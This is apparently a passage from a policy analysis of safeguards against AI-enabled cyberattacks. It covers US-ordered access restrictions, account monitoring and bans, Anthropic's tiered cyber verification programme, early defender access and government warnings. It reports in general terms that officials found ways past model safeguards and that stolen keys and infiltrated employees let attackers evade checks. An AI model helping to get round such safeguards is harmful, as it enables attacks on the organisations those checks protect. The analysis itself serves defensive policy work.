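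The US government didn't consider those safeguards sufficient. Within days of the launch, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways past the safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Both models were back by 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked the technique that prompted the order in over 99% of cases. The figure doesn't show how well the filter handles other techniques.

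Nationality is also a poor substitute for a threat profile. A rule against non-American users would exclude a British hospital's security team but admit an American extortionist. Such a rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but they are among the attackers best able to disguise their identity and location.

In December Anthropic said it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption. Martin reports that the decision followed pressure from the US National Security Agency on AI companies, which had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. A rule for all customers means Anthropic doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, but it also deprives honest cryptographers of help in finding weaknesses before criminals do.

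### Monitoring and bans

Intent is often hard to judge from a single request, which is why Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubted that refusals could solve the problem. Monitoring covers a user's behaviour over time, so someone who scans hundreds of unrelated companies and then sorts stolen passwords is much easier to recognise than someone who asks one question about passwords.

The drawback of bans is that an attacker may reach many victims first, and faster AI agents let attackers do more damage before they are detected. A ban at the end of the day would have come too late for the company whose cloud systems an attacker took over in three hours, though it could have protected the next victim.

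A ban also sets some attackers back more than others. A group such as GTG-1002 may have to rebuild software designed around one company's model. A criminal with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another key, leaving the real owner with the bill and a suspended service. The company can still detect stolen keys by monitoring for sudden changes in a customer's behaviour.

### Identity checks and verified access

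A filter based only on requests can't easily distinguish a professional security tester from an extortionist with the same skills. To help tell them apart, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program checks who the user is and what the work is for.

The access programme is for work that the safeguards interrupt, such as confirming that an exploit works or testing a system with its owner's permission. Most people who write software don't need it. Anthropic says its ordinary models can review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the programme has three tiers of access instead of one.

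The tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access (a red team is a group that imitates attackers to test defences). Organisations that use Claude through Anthropic's API or its Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, and subscribers on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans can apply for Defense Access. People who use Claude through another company's coding tool or app can apply only for the first two tiers, according to Anthropic. An earlier version of the rules made the programme free and required applicants to let the company retain their data (Anthropic). Retaining data makes misuse easier to investigate, but the requirement is awkward for security firms that have promised their clients confidentiality.

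Anthropic's September approval email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), says that the company will no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty hunting by default, but that monitoring will continue. The approval covers one Anthropic account for one organisation, so a team with several accounts would have to apply for each.

Such checks are most likely to deter people who need anonymity or have no plausible employer. They are weaker against insiders, who share their organisation's access, and against anyone who steals an approved organisation's keys. States can also place people inside legitimate companies, as shown by the North Korean operatives who got programming jobs with Claude's help. Verified accounts are therefore more valuable targets than ordinary ones, which is a good reason to keep monitoring them.

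Verification can also exclude honest people, because an independent researcher, a student or a small charity may find it harder than a large security company to prove a legitimate purpose. It may admit attackers too, since the student in Changsha who had interned at a security company might have looked, on paper, much like the people the programme is meant to help.

OpenAI has a similar division between ordinary users and approved defenders. RUSI also mentions GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier OpenAI model for security work.

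### Project Glasswing and the defenders' head start

Project Glasswing gives selected defenders a powerful Anthropic model before others can use it without the usual safeguards. Its members first had Mythos Preview and then, from June, Mythos 5. Anthropic worked with the US government to offer Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some of the safeguards lifted.

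Access has since widened. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. So the company now relies more on checking applicants and less on keeping the group small.

The project has found many flaws. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, says that Mythos had already found thousands of serious ones. Anthropic has found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, though that alone doesn't show that the restrictions worked.

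Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and the affected organisations install it. WannaCry spread widely although Microsoft had released a fix about two months earlier. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because some use it to create exploits, as in Google's November case. Organisations that update slowly may therefore be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

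Defenders had a head start of about five months this time, from Anthropic's launch of Mythos 5 on 9 June until Moonshot published the weights of a roughly equal model in November. They lost more than two weeks of that while Mythos 5 was offline, but their use of Mythos Preview before June lengthens the period. Several respondents in GovAI's survey doubted that four months would be enough.

Software makers evidently used the time. Martin (2026) reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that they had issued fixes at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks by then. Organisations have found it harder to keep up with the fixes. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* warned them to expect updates for problems that had built up over decades. According to Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, the Financial Stability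 Board, which monitors the global financial system, cautioned that faster patching could itself cause disruption if firms can't test changes safely. A bank willing to risk an outage can install an update overnight, but a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

A head start also does little to stop attacks that use stolen passwords or deceptive phone calls, which don't depend on software flaws. A group like Scattered Spider, which relies on these methods, would lose very little if companies fixed every published flaw.

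### Protecting weights and sharing intelligence

Someone who steals a closed model's weights permanently escapes its developer's monitoring, but the theft becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up. If open-weight models are six months behind, the thief gains roughly a six-month lead over people who wait for a free equivalent. That lead is worth little to most criminals, who already get useful results from older models, but potentially a lot to a state with a particular target. It could also be worth far more just after a large jump in ability than during steady progress.

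All of a closed developer's other safeguards depend on keeping its weights secret. Attackers at RAND's OC5 level are the hardest to keep out, but even a developer that fails to stop them can stop the much larger number of attackers at lower levels.

Companies can also pool what they know. The operators in Google's November case held keys for several companies' models, so any one company might have seen only part of the operation. MITRE has added GTG-1002 to its catalogue, which lets defenders look for similar behaviour even if the next group uses a different model. Governments can combine such reports with intelligence that companies can't collect, and warn people who have never heard of the attacker. Sharing these records puts privacy at risk, because they may contain the conversations of innocent users or of people whose accounts were stolen.

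### What governments tell defenders to assume

In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that powerful AI models could be used in attacks within months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes them as saying that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". It also links their advice to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may quickly catch up with American AI. Those four states have quite different aims in hacking, so a defender still has to consider which of them would have a reason to attack.

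New Zealand's NCSC says organisations "should assume that they will be compromised". It advises them to watch for suspicious behaviour inside their networks, prepare a response and connect as few systems as possible to the internet. This advice doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is, so it remains useful when threat profiles go out of date.

By November the British agency had evidence from real incidents as well as forecasts. It said that attackers with AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and learned from failures more immediately than attackers without them. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and established security practices would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. An organisation can no longer count on a forgotten password or an unprotected system going unnoticed for years.

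NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December, after AISI's result on Zero Energy. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and says that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. The typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so the price is unlikely to exclude many attackers.

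The NCSC also warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, which helps only organisations that are watching for them and can respond in time. It advises organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, fix the remaining ones within hours and assume that old systems nobody can update or monitor may already be compromised.

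The November warning is about people using open-weight models or resold access against ordinary weaknesses, while the December warning is mostly about what attackers could do with models that still have safeguards. A company that plans only for the first group may have less than a year before the two groups become hard to tell apart. RUSI suggests that once attackers and defenders have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and insider access. Model safeguards do little to stop insiders who already have physical access to the equipment they want to attack.
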